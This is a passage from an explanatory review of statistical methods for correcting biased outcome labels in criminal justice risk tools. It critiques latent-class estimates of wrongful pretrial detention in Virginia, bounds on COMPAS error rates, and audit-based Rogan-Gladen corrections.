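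The tool's recommendation and the judge's decision can't determine the answer alone, so the model also relies on predictors such as past missed court dates and drug history. It assumes that these predictors affect the recommendation and the decision only by making failure more likely. This assumption is hard to accept for a tool that calculates its recommendation from the same facts. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues nevertheless used the model to estimate wrongful detention rates by race in one Virginia county, where they had no records of new offences or missed court dates after release. They also assume that the tool does better than chance, which rules out the solution with the failure and non-failure labels swapped.

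Their simulations also show how little data there can be on people who would be among the most important in a study of wrongful detention. In a typical dataset of 1,000 people, the first record flagged only about 63 who would not fail. For this group, one coefficient in the judge's equation had a true value of 0 and a typical error of about 3, compared with about 0.4 for the same coefficient among flagged people who would fail.

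### Using future fines to judge verdicts

Another design needs only one record and does not assume a logistic curve. Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, use it to estimate how often judges in Virginia's General District Courts convict innocent people and acquit guilty ones. The record is the verdict and the latent class is guilt. The design relies on a special regressor, which is a continuous variable that affects the true outcome but is unrelated to the verdict once guilt and the other known facts are given. Their special regressor is the average yearly amount of criminal fines a defendant received after the trial.

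Their reasoning starts from the formula

conviction rate = wrongful conviction rate + (1 − wrongful conviction rate − wrongful acquittal rate) × share who are guilty.

The share of defendants who are guilty changes with future fines, but the rates of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal do not. Researchers can therefore estimate both rates from people at the extremes, whose guilt or innocence is nearly certain. If almost everyone with very high future fines is guilty, the acquittal rate in that group is approximately the wrongful acquittal rate. If almost everyone with no future fines is innocent, the conviction rate in that group is approximately the wrongful conviction rate.

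Kanaya and Taylor applied this to 652,746 misdemeanour trials for traffic or violent offences. All the defendants had a past arrest or conviction, and none had pleaded guilty.

| | Wrongful acquittal, traffic | Wrongful acquittal, violent | Wrongful conviction, traffic | Wrongful conviction, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 17.8% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 45.7% |
| Black men | 17.6% | 41.7% | 69.6% | 48.3% |
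| White women | 18.2% | 31.5% | 56.6% | 54.3% |
| White men | 18.4% | 38.3% | 63.7% | 42.2% |

Kanaya and Taylor see no obvious pattern by race or gender, which is a fair description of wrongful acquittals in traffic cases. But in violent cases, the wrongful acquittal rate was ten percentage points higher for Black women than for white women and three points higher for Black men than for white men, with standard errors of about one point. Those standard errors are probably too small, because they don't account for Kanaya and Taylor choosing future fines after comparing several candidates.

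Kanaya and Taylor say their wrongful conviction rates deserve little trust. Some people with no later fines are guilty, so the method could not use the low end of the range of fines. They assumed instead that the conviction rate rises fastest at the level of fines where exactly half of the defendants are guilty. If 70% were guilty at that level, the estimated wrongful conviction rate for white men in traffic cases would fall from 64% to about 52%. Taken literally, the published figures mean that judges convicted 82% of guilty white men in traffic trials and 64% of innocent ones, so a conviction would be only weak evidence of guilt.

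The estimates of wrongful acquittals are better supported because the conviction rate stopped rising at high levels of future fines in every group, as we would expect if nearly everyone there were guilty. But it would also stop rising if the share who were guilty levelled off at 90%. Suppose judges acquit 10% of guilty defendants and convict 30% of innocent ones. If 90% of defendants were guilty, 16% would be acquitted (9 points from guilty defendants and 7 from innocent ones), so treating them all as guilty would make the estimated rate of wrongful acquittals too high.

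The exclusion restriction could fail if a verdict changes later behaviour or if judges notice something that also predicts future offending. Kanaya and Taylor tested whether convictions change future fines in Chesterfield County, where the court assigns judges at random. They estimated that conviction lowered future fines by 0.08 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.19. They call the effect small, but the data are compatible with effects from about −0.45 to 0.29 standard deviations.

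They also consider a weaker condition, in which judges are more likely to convict people with higher future fines even when guilt is the same. They describe the wrongful acquittal estimates as upper bounds in that case, but the condition makes them lower bounds, because judges would wrongly acquit other guilty people at least as often as those with the highest future fines.

Kanaya and Taylor's approach resembles that of Arnold and colleagues, but it looks for defendants who are certain to be guilty rather than extending a line to a judge who releases everyone. It would be hard to apply to pretrial failure, because the special regressor must take values at which people are almost certain to fail. Even in the top risk category of Picard and colleagues' New York tool, more than a quarter of people were not rearrested.

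### Filling in the unknowns from outside

Mikhaeil and colleagues instead address label bias by building their stated beliefs about the errors into the model. A Bayesian model starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown is before the researcher sees the data, and updates it with the data.

They test this on the simulated link between neighbourhood, arrests and crime that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues devised. In a simplified form, the model is:

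offending = β × policing + chance

arrests = α × policing + γ × offending + chance

People in heavily policed areas may have more arrests because police catch more of them (α) or because they offend more (β). From the data, we can estimate only the combined effect, α + γβ, where γ is the effect of offending on arrests. If α and γ are both 0.4 and β is 0.2, the combined effect is 0.48. It would also be 0.48 if α were 0.48 and there were no difference in offending (β = 0). More data would make the estimate of 0.48 more precise but would not separate the effect of policing from that of offending.

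Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore gave β and γ narrow priors centred on the true values, which they knew because they had simulated the data. The model then predicted offending almost as well as a model trained on true offending, and its errors were not correlated with neighbourhood policing. When they centred the priors on wrong values, accuracy fell. With a wrong value of β, the errors were again correlated with neighbourhood policing, so the model rated people in some areas too high or too low. The good result with correct priors is weak evidence of how the model would perform on real arrests, for which nobody knows β.

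Their example with real data is more persuasive. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey asks people whether a doctor has diagnosed them with diabetes and also measures their blood sugar, so it has both the imperfect record and a measure close to the truth. An earlier study had estimated that 29% of people with diabetes and no health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

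Mikhaeil and colleagues used that knowledge to build a model in which uninsured people must have more severe diabetes before they receive a diagnosis. They also assumed that doctors never diagnose diabetes by mistake. Trained only on diagnoses, the model produced risk estimates close to those from a model trained on the blood tests. Ordinary regressions on diagnoses underestimated the risk, and more so for uninsured people when insurance was a predictor.

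The correction worked because someone had already measured how many cases went undiagnosed in each group. For crime, Mikhaeil and colleagues say that nobody can observe the true rate, and recommend varying the assumed values to see how much the predictions change.

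## The Virginia study of risk recommendations and judges

Hochstedler Webb and colleagues fitted their two-record model to data on defendants in one Virginia county. They treated the VPRAI's recommendation and the judge's decision as imperfect records of true failure, and let the error rates of both records differ by race.

### The defendants and the two records

The data cover people admitted to jail in Prince William County, Virginia, from January 2016 to December 2019. The researchers kept Black and white defendants charged with misdemeanours, driving under the influence or firearm offences, because they could reconstruct the tool's recommendation for those charges. The Norfolk man's felony drug charge would have excluded him. The final sample was 1,990 people, whose cases went before 17 judicial officers.

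| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 987 | 1,003 |
| Past missed court dates (average) | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Past violent arrests (average) | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| Unemployed | 35% | 29% |
| History of drug abuse | 44% | 34% |
| Tool advised detention | 19.1% | 7.0% |
| Judge detained | 59.5% | 45.0% |

The tool recommended detention for 259 people, and judges detained four times as many, 1,038. The shares detained in the study are far above the statewide shares in the Commission's 2023 data, which count only people who stayed in jail for the whole pretrial period. The paper defines detention as the court's final decision and does not explain how it classifies someone who was offered bond but couldn't pay.

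The paper's uncorrected regression coefficients can be converted back into counts, which show how judges responded to the advice.

| Tool's advice | Black defendants detained | White defendants detained |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | 165 of 189 (87%) | 58 of 70 (83%) |
| Release | 422 of 798 (53%) | 393 of 933 (42%) |

Most of the racial gap in detention therefore arose among people whom the tool would have released.

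### The estimates

The model estimates a true failure rate of 17.9%. The paper doesn't report rates by race, but they can be calculated from its other figures. For example, the tool flagged 7.0% of white defendants. The model implies that it flagged 49.3% of those who would fail and almost none of the rest, so about 14.2% of white defendants would fail.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail if released | 21.6% | 14.2% |
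| Tool's sensitivity | 86.0% | 49.3% |
| Tool's false positive rate | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| Detention rate, people who would fail | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| Detention rate, people who would not fail | 51.4% | 39.7% |
| Detention rate, everyone | 59.5% | 45.0% |

The tool's overall specificity is 99.6%. The fifth row shows what the paper calls wrongful detention. The racial gap in wrongful detention is 11.7 points, and the gap among people who would fail is 12.0 points. The gap in raw detention rates is 14.5 points, so correcting for estimated risk removes less than three points, about a fifth of the raw gap.

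The correction is small because the model's estimates of who would fail closely match the tool's flags. It estimates that about 254 of the 259 people whom the tool flagged would fail, along with only about 100 of the 1,731 others. The wrongful detention rate is therefore close to the detention rate among people whom the tool advised releasing, which was 53% for Black defendants and 42% for white defendants before any modelling. The model lowers each figure by a point or two.

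### Race is missing from the failure equation

The equation for true failure has four predictors: the numbers of past missed court dates and past violent arrests, unemployment, and a history of drug abuse. Race appears only in the equations for the tool's and the judge's errors. If Black and white defendants who are alike on these four predictors fail at different rates, for example because their housing or pending cases differ, the model treats the difference as error.

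The tool flagged Black defendants 2.7 times as often as white defendants. In the model, the four predictors make Black defendants about 1.5 times as likely to fail. Differences in error rates must account for the rest of the ratio, and nearly all of that is in sensitivity, which is 86.0% for Black defendants and 49.3% for white defendants, a ratio of about 1.7. The large racial difference in sensitivity is therefore mostly the part of the flagging gap that the four predictors don't explain. If race were added to the failure equation, only the assumed shape of the curves would separate failure from error.

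The predictors also contain errors. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues assume that the predictors are measured correctly, but acknowledge that this is unlikely for arrest records. Drug history is the most concerning because it has the largest coefficient of the yes/no predictors, multiplying the estimated odds of failure by about seven. The state's scoring manual, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), lets officers infer drug abuse from past drug convictions, among other evidence. If police arrest Black drug users more often than white ones, some of the ten-point difference in recorded drug history comes from policing, and this raises the model's estimate of the true failure rate for Black defendants.

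### The tool scores the same facts

The model's exclusion restriction is that its four predictors affect the advice only through true failure. The manual also shows that this restriction cannot hold, because the tool adds up points for eight facts, four of which closely resemble the model's predictors.

| Fact that the tool scores | Points | Counterpart in the failure equation |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed at arrest | 1 | Unemployment |
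| History of drug abuse | 2 | History of drug abuse |
| Two or more missed court dates | 1 | Number of missed dates |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 | Number of violent arrests |
| Under community supervision | 2 | None |
| Pending charge | 2 | None |
| Past conviction | 2 | None |
| Felony drug, theft or fraud charge | 3 | None |

Suppose two men would both come to court and stay out of trouble. Each has a pending charge, a past conviction and a history of drug abuse, which together give a score of 6 and risk level 3. One has also just lost his job, which raises his score to 7 and his level to 4. The software bases its recommendation on the level and the type of charge, so unemployment can change the recommendation even though both men would have the same outcome. The model assumes this cannot happen, so it attributes the link between unemployment and "detain" recommendations to unemployment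 causing or predicting failure.

The coefficients are consistent with this. The uncorrected regression predicts the tool's advice from the four facts. The corrected coefficients, which are meant to predict true failure, are only 8% to 19% larger. (The paper's text describes most of them as smaller, but its table shows that all four are larger.) The latent class may therefore be closer to the people the VPRAI tends to flag than to the people who would miss court or reoffend.

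The last four facts in the table account for 9 of the tool's 14 points. The felony item should seldom apply to this sample, but the other three account for 6 of the remaining 11 points. If more Black defendants had pending charges, past convictions or active supervision, the tool would flag them more often than white defendants with the same four predictors. The difference could reflect real risk or heavier policing, and either would appear in the model as higher sensitivity for Black defendants.

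Judges may also have seen different advice from what the researchers modeled. After the software fills in its recommendation, a pretrial officer makes one too, and the manual requires the two to agree in at least 85% of an agency's cases. The researchers used a reconstruction of the software's recommendation, so when an officer overrode it, the model could count a judge who followed the officer as having rejected the advice.

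### Estimates that rest on almost nobody

One of the model's equations describes how often judges detain people who would fail if released, in cases where the tool advised release. Its coefficient for race is 15.6, with a standard error of 182.6. The model estimates that judges detained every Black defendant in this category and 71% of the white ones. When a rate is exactly 100%, any very large coefficient fits about equally well, which makes the standard error very large. The researchers note this problem, which statisticians call perfect separation.

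The category contains only about 30 Black defendants, by the model's estimate, and nobody can identify them. The other results depend little on this category. If judges had detained 71% of these people too, the detention rate for Black defendants who would fail would drop from 88.8% to about 85%, and the wrongful detention rate would rise by about one percentage point.

Some coefficients with small standard errors are just as unreliable. The paper concludes that among people who would not fail, judges are more likely to detain Black defendants whatever the tool recommends. For those the tool recommended detaining, the race coefficient is 9.8 with a standard error of 1.9, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. But the model places five or six Black defendants and practically no white ones in this category, so there is no white detention rate for comparison.

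The standard errors are also implausibly small. Among people who would not fail and whom the tool advised releasing, the race coefficient for judges is 0.46 with a standard error of 0.018. In the uncorrected regression, which compares everyone with "release" advice, the standard error is 0.097. The corrected estimate can't plausibly be five times as precise when it also depends on inferring who belongs in the comparison. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues also treat every decision as independent, although they note that decisions by the same judicial officer are probably correlated. With only 17 officers, that correlation would make the true margins of error wider still.

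### The simulations and the case for the method

The researchers tested the method on simulated data with four combinations of sample size and error rates, generating 500 datasets for each.

| Simulated setting | People | Typical error of main coefficient, corrected | Typical error, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large errors in both records | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Small errors in both records | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
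| Perfect first record | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Second record has no false positives | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The true coefficient was −2. In the first setting, the corrected and uncorrected estimates were off by the same amount on average, about 0.10, so the correction helped by making the estimates vary less across datasets. When the first record was perfect, the method estimated a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 97.7%, so it can detect a nearly flawless record. In the setting with 10,000 people, many of the fits had numerical problems, and the researchers were still working on larger samples.

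These results are good, but the simulated conditions were more favorable than those in Prince William County. About 65% of the simulated people truly failed, compared with an estimated 18% in Virginia. In the simulations, the variable that predicted failure was unrelated to the variables that drove the errors, whereas Black defendants in Virginia had about twice as many past missed court dates and violent arrests as white defendants. The simulated predictor also had no direct effect on the first record, so the simulations did not test what happens when a tool calculates its recommendation from the predictors.

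The argument for the method is mainly practical. Earlier corrections needed known error rates, assumed that one kind of error never happens, or handled only one record. This one needs no sample of known outcomes, and it allows the second decision-maker to see the first decision. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues suggest using it for child welfare screening, welfare fraud detection and public housing, where algorithms also advise officials. Without known outcomes in these settings, however, nobody can check whether the latent class is the right one. In Virginia, a partial check later became possible.

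### The check against recorded outcomes

Hochstedler Webb and Wells analyzed the same 1,990 defendants again in their 2025 software paper. This time they had recorded outcomes for the people whom judges released, although the 2023 paper had reported having none, and they do not explain where the records came from. They used the AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5, to compare how well failure was predicted by the tool's yes/no recommendation and by the probability of failure that the model calculates from the four facts.

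| Predictor | Measured against | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's recommendation | Recorded outcomes of released people | 0.496 |
| Model's risk estimate | Recorded outcomes of released people | 0.668 |
| Model's risk estimate | The model's own latent class, everyone | 0.838 |

The last figure is close to circular. For each defendant, the researchers replaced the missing outcome with the model's probability of failure given the four facts, the tool's advice and the judge's decision. That probability is calculated partly from the risk estimate being tested, so a model can score well without any outcome data. Suppose a model gives half of the defendants a 10% risk and the other half a 30% risk, and those same risks are then used in place of outcomes. Its AUC would be 0.66, whatever the defendants went on to do.

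The AUC of 0.668 is better evidence. The average estimated risk was 19.4% among released people with a recorded failure and 13.4% among the others, so the four facts are somewhat related to recorded failure. The AUC is also within the range of 0.64 to 0.73 that a review found for six other pretrial tools. But it only weakly supports the correction, because the uncorrected coefficients are all smaller by roughly similar proportions. They would rank defendants in nearly the same order and probably have a similar AUC.

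The comparison with the tool is also uneven because the tool gives a yes/no answer, while the other predictor is a graded score. The tool had flagged only 36 of the 952 people judges released. If 20% of the 952 had a recorded failure, which would be plausible given the statewide rates, the tool's AUC could not have exceeded 0.60 even if all 36 had failed.

### What selective release does to the check

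An AUC just below 0.5 means that released people whom the tool had flagged failed slightly less often than other released people. Assuming the same 20% failure rate, about 6 of the 36 had a recorded failure, compared with about 7 if the flag had no predictive value.

This doesn't prove the tool was useless. Judges detained 223 of the 259 people it flagged, and they presumably released the ones who seemed safest. Suppose 130 of the 259 (50%) would have failed if released, compared with 20% of everyone else. If judges could tell which flagged people were safer and released 36, of whom 7 (19%) failed, the tool would look no better than chance among released people even though it was quite informative. Judges may also have ordered supervision for some of the 36, which could have prevented failures. And 36 people are too few for a precise estimate.

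Selective release cannot justify the model's estimates in the same way, because the model already accounts for the judge's decision and still puts practically all of the 36 in the class that would fail. If 20% of released people had a recorded failure, either the records missed about 30 failures among these 36 people or the latent class is not what the records measure. The second explanation is much more likely because, although missed arrests could explain a few of the unrecorded failures, courts easily notice missed court dates.

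Hochstedler Webb and Wells conclude from the AUCs that their model predicts better than chance and better than the VPRAI. The figures support this among the people whom judges released. Hochstedler Webb and Wells prefer the analysis of everyone because it avoids the missing outcomes, but it does so by filling them in with the model's predictions. Their package also includes an altered, synthetic version of the data, in which the tool's AUC among released people is 0.716, so a reader who tried only the synthetic example would think the tool was much better.

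### A second fit of the same model

In an appendix to the 2025 paper, the researchers fit the same equations to data on the same defendants by Bayesian simulation. The coefficients can be converted into rates using the average value of each.

| | EM algorithm | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's sensitivity (Black, white) | 86%, 49% | 50%, 31% |
| Tool's false positive rate (Black, white) | 0.7%, almost 0 | 3%, 5% |
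| Wrongful detention (Black, white) | 51%, 40% | 48%, 38% |

The tool's estimated sensitivity falls sharply for both groups, and the small racial difference in false positives reverses. The estimates of wrongful detention barely change.

The Bayesian fit is less useful as a check on the other fit because it makes little use of whether the judge followed the tool in each case. Its equations treat the tool's advice and the judge's decision as two separate outcomes, and average over the advice when predicting the decision. Its coefficients therefore imply that judges detained at most about two thirds of the white defendants whom the tool flagged, when they actually detained 83%. The disagreement between the two fits is still a sign that the sensitivity estimates depend heavily on the fitting method, a dependence the paper does not discuss.

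### Findings that do not need the latent class

A racial gap remains without any model. When the tool advised release, judges detained Black defendants almost 11 percentage points more often. When it advised detention, the gap was about four points, which could easily be chance. These comparisons don't require assumptions about who would fail if released, but they don't adjust for the charge, and the sample includes charges as different as drunk driving and firearm offenses.

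Estimating the gap in wrongful detention from this gap requires an assumption about risk, but the estimate does not depend much on which assumption is used. Each row below reproduces the counts of advice and decisions for both groups.

| Assumption | Would fail (Black, white) | Tool's sensitivity (Black, white) | Wrongful detention (Black, white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 21.6%, 14.2% | 86.0%, 49.3% | 51.4%, 39.7% |
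| Tool equally sensitive for both groups | 28.4%, 10.3% | 67.5%, 67.5% | 50.6%, 41.0% |
| Advice and decisions unrelated to failure | Any | 19.1%, 7.0% | 59.5%, 45.0% |

The second row assumes that the tool flags nobody wrongly and that, in each group, judges detain 71% of the would-be failures it misses. The gap in wrongful detention is about 10 to 15 points in all three rows.

The disparity could still disappear if judges saw risk that the tool missed. Suppose judges wrongly detained 39.7% of Black defendants, the same as the estimate for white defendants, and also detained every Black defendant whom the tool recommended releasing but who would fail. To produce the observed number of detentions, about 37% of all Black defendants would have to be people who would fail, compared with 14% of white defendants. In New York, Arnold and colleagues estimated a gap of nine percentage points between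 the two groups. A gap of 23 points seems unlikely among people charged mostly with lesser offences, but these data can't rule it out.

The paper's interpretation of the 17.9% failure rate, the 99.6% specificity and the sensitivities of 86.0% and 49.3% depends on the latent class being pretrial failure, and the recorded outcomes suggest that it isn't. So does its finding that judges "appropriately" detain 88.8% of Black defendants and 76.8% of white defendants who would fail. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues argue that tools like the VPRAI may entrench racial inequality, partly because this one recommends detention more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same true outcome. The tool did flag Black defendants nearly three times as often as white defendants, but the second row of the table shows that the same counts are consistent with a tool that treats both groups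 alike.

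## Sensitivity bounds and audited samples

The counts from Prince William County fit several sets of error rates, and Hochstedler Webb and colleagues relied on their equations to choose among them. Researchers who distrust such equations can instead do a sensitivity analysis, in which they assume some number of errors and work out every result that could follow. They can also do an audit, in which they check a sample of records against better evidence and count the errors.

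### Bounds for a risk tool

In their 2020 paper on biased labels, Fogliato and colleagues apply sensitivity analysis to risk tools. They start from α, the share of all people in a group who reoffended with no arrest on record. The data don't identify these people, so the number the tool flagged is unknown. Assuming first that it flagged all of them, and then that it flagged none, gives the limits for each error rate.

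Let *H* be the number of hidden reoffenders, which is α times the size of the group. Let *N* be the number of people with no arrest on record, and *F* the number of them that the tool flagged. Let *R* be the number of people with an arrest on record, and *M* the number of them that the tool did not flag.

- True false positive rate: from (*F* − *H*) / (*N* − *H*) to *F* / (*N* − *H*)
- True false negative rate: from *M* / (*R* + *H*) to (*M* + *H*) / (*R* + *H*)
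- True positive predictive value (PPV): from (*R* − *M*) / (*R* − *M* + *F*) to (*R* − *M* + *H*) / (*R* − *M* + *F*)

If the tool flagged every hidden reoffender, the false positive and false negative rates are at their lowest and PPV is at its highest. PPV equals its recorded value if the tool flagged no hidden reoffenders. The formulas hold as long as the tool flagged at least *H* of the people without an arrest and left at least *H* of them unflagged.

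### The COMPAS gaps under equal reoffending

The Florida counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a medium or high score as a flag.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, flagged | 505 | 1,369 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 461 | 532 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 349 | 805 |
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 1,139 | 990 |

The rearrest rates are 39% for white defendants and 51% for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues ask what the error rates would be if 51% of each group actually reoffended and the records for Black defendants were complete. Then α, the share of white defendants who reoffended without being rearrested, would be 0.12, or 294 of 2,454 people. The white false positive rate would be at least (349 − 294) / (1,488 − 294), or 4.6%, and at most 349 / 1,194, or 29.2%.

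| Hidden white reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 100 of 294 | 20.9% | 52.0% | 70.8% |
| 154 of 294 | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77.2% |
| All 294 | 4.6% | 36.6% | 93.6% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |

In these data, the groups' error rates would still differ if the groups reoffended equally often. Some critics of ProPublica explained the unequal error rates as a by-product of unequal rearrest rates, which suggests that the differences would disappear. The gap in false positive rates is wider than the recorded one if COMPAS flagged more than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in false negative rates is wider if it flagged fewer than 52%. No flagged share makes either rate equal across the groups. Every share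 widens at least one of the gaps, and any share between 23% and 52% widens both.

The gap in false negative rates could shrink only if hidden reoffenders were more likely to be flagged than those whom police arrested. Fogliato and colleagues think this unlikely. A tool that counts past arrests would tend to flag hidden reoffenders less often, since people whom police rarely catch have shorter records. The extreme rows are also unlikely, because in the paper's simulations the hidden reoffenders were scattered across the range of scores.

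The range for the AUC is much less informative. The recorded AUC is about 0.69 for both groups. With an α of 0.05, the true AUC for white defendants lies between 0.63 and 0.76, and with an α of 0.12 it lies between 0.51 and 0.84. At 0.51, COMPAS would be barely better than chance for white defendants, and at 0.84 it would outperform most pretrial tools.

### How easily calibration fails

Researchers often test calibration by fitting a logistic regression of rearrest on the score and race, and treat the tool as calibrated if the coefficient for race is not statistically significant. COMPAS passes this test. Fogliato and colleagues found that with an α of 0.04 it could fail, depending on which white defendants reoffended without being recorded, and that with an α of 0.07 it would fail whichever defendants those were. White defendants would then be more likely to reoffend than Black defendants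 with the same score. An α of 0.07 means that the records miss about 15% of white reoffenders and no Black ones. A difference in recording that large is plausible for drug offences, but the evidence on violent arrests supports it less.

A second test compares rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels. COMPAS passes (p = 0.49), but 20 hidden reoffenders would make it fail if they all had a score of 8. When the researchers ruled out placements that hid more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any level, the number rose only to 30. Both numbers assume the most damaging placement allowed, so they are weak evidence of what probably happened. The result for an α of 0.07 is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the placement.

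*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that uneven follow-up in ProPublica's file inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, which changes PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. If correcting this lowered both groups' rearrest rates in the same proportion, the α that equalises reoffending would be about 0.10 instead of 0.12.

### Pennsylvania

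A score can also be miscalibrated for recorded rearrest but calibrated for actual reoffending. That may be true of the Pennsylvania score that overestimated white offenders' rearrest risk. Of the 31,607 white offenders in the test set, 13,552 were rearrested. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the score would be calibrated for reoffending if as few as 1,001 others had reoffended without being rearrested. Those 1,001 would make up 6.9% of all white reoffenders, including those who were rearrested.

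The 6.9% is a minimum because it assumes the most helpful placement, with 879 of the 1,001 in the top five of the ten score levels. In the regression test, calibration was possible for some placements when α was between 0.03 and 0.13. Above 0.13, the score could underestimate the risk of white offenders.

A developer who trusted the arrest data would lower white offenders' scores and so widen the racial gap in scores. A fairly small difference in the chance of arrest would make that change a mistake, but the calculation doesn't show that such a difference exists.

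### Dropping the assumptions

The results so far assume that there are no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are complete. Fogliato and colleagues call both assumptions implausible and adopt them to keep the formulas simple. The second is easy to drop because the bounds for one group don't depend on the errors in the other. If α is 0.12 in both groups, the ranges for COMPAS are:

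| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 4.6% to 29.2% | 26.7% to 59.6% |
| False negative rate | 36.6% to 59.9% | 22.7% to 41.6% |

The ranges now overlap, so either the false positive rates or the false negative rates could be equal across the groups, but not both. Equal false positive rates would require COMPAS to have flagged nearly all the hidden Black reoffenders and almost none of the hidden white ones, and equal false negative rates would require the reverse.

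To account for false arrests, suppose also that 49 white defendants, or 2%, have an arrest on record but did not reoffend. They should be counted among the people who did not reoffend, and COMPAS may have flagged any number of them. The range for the white false positive rate then widens slightly, to between 4.4% and 32.0%.

In a supplement, Fogliato and colleagues tried to replace the range with an estimate of the share of reoffenders whom the records miss. They used two estimators, both of which assume that this share is constant within each race. One also assumes that some people are certain to reoffend, and it gave 12% to 18% for white defendants and 7% to 12% for Black defendants, depending on the model. The other assumes that everyone is certain either to reoffend or not to, and it gave about 55% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants. The researchers attribute the results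 to unrealistic assumptions and weak models.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai treat the racial difference that remains among similar people in the COMPAS data as bias in the data, which in effect picks one value of α. They also complain that data on offending are lacking, which is a better reason to try many values than to pick one.

### Correcting a rate with an audit

Sensitivity analysis cannot show which value of α is right. An audit can, if auditors have evidence good enough to tell who really failed. They estimate the sensitivity and specificity of the records from the sample and use them to correct the rate in the full data:

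true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the estimator as Rogan and Gladen did in 1978, by taking the formula for the recorded rate and solving it for the true rate. To compare groups, researchers apply the estimator to each group separately.

In a hypothetical county, 4,000 Black and 4,000 white defendants are released, and auditors check a random 400 files from each group.

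| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failure rate, all files | 21.5% | 15.25% |
| Audited people who failed | 120 | 120 |
| Of these, failure on record | 72 | 54 |
| Audited people who did not fail | 280 | 280 |
| Of these, no failure on record | 266 | 273 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Corrected failure rate | 30% | 30% |

For Black defendants, the corrected rate is (0.215 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.165 / 0.55 = 30%, and the recorded gap of 6.25 points disappears. If the auditors had pooled the two groups and used the average error rates, the corrected gap would have been 12.8 points, about twice the recorded one. An audit that ignores race can therefore give a less accurate estimate of the gap than no audit.

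The corrected gap is also much less precise. With *r* for the recorded rate among *n* files, *s* for the sensitivity among *m* audited failures, *c* for the specificity among *k* audited non-failures and *t* for the corrected rate, the variance is

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *s*(1 − *s*)*t*²/*m* + *c*(1 − *c*)(1 − *t*)²/*k*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

The standard errors are 3.2 points for Black defendants and 3.8 for white defendants, and nearly 90% of the variance comes from the small audit. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −10 to 10 points. The interval for the recorded gap is narrower, from 4.6 to 7.9 points, but it excludes the true gap.

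A better method is available when the audited files are a random sample of the files being studied. Among the audited Black defendants, 72 of the 86 with a recorded failure had truly failed, and so had 48 of the 314 without one. Applying those shares to all 860 files with a recorded failure and the 3,140 without one gives 720 + 480 = 1,200 failures, which is again 30%, but the interval for the gap narrows to about ±5 points. Narrowing it to ±3 would take about 1,400 audited files per group. These shares depend on how common failure is, so an audit from another county can't supply them. Researchers who use an outside audit need the first formula and have to assume that the records are equally accurate in both places.

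An audit covers only released defendants, but researchers can combine it with the judge-assignment method. For New York, that method gave an average risk of 43.6% for Black defendants and 34.6% for white defendants. If an audit found that the files recorded 90% of failures by Black defendants and 80% of those by white defendants, with no false records, the corrected rates would be 48% and 43%. The gap would shrink from nine points to about five, assuming the files would have missed the same shares of failures among detained defendants had they been released.

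### When the denominator is close to zero

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a small denominator magnifies every error in the numerator. Suppose 20% of defendants commit a new assault. Weak records have sensitivity 0.20, which is roughly the chance that a simple assault leads to an arrest, and strong records have sensitivity 0.80. Both have specificity 0.95, so the recorded rates are 8% and 20%. The table gives the corrected rate if the audit gets specificity slightly wrong.

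| Specificity from the audit | Corrected rate, weak records | Corrected rate, strong records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25% | 21% |
| 0.95 (correct) | 20% | 20% |
| 0.94 | 14% | 19% |
| 0.92 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.90 | −20% | 14% |

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the correction often produces negative rates. A negative rate is a useful warning that the audit is wrong or describes different records. For example, the recorded rate cannot be 8% if more than 8% of the people who did not fail have a false record. Chance in a small audit can also produce a negative rate.

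In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) in an East African study tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An outside study had checked the test on 221 people with HIV and 32 without, and one of the 32 falsely tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that false positive, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

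Izbicki and colleagues also warn against intervals that treat the audited error rates as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval accounts for uncertainty in those rates, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes it as performing poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, recommends repeatedly resampling the main data and the audit together and recalculating the corrected rate each time. If some resamples make the records look no better than chance, it advises reporting bounds instead of discarding those resamples.

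### Choosing and checking the files

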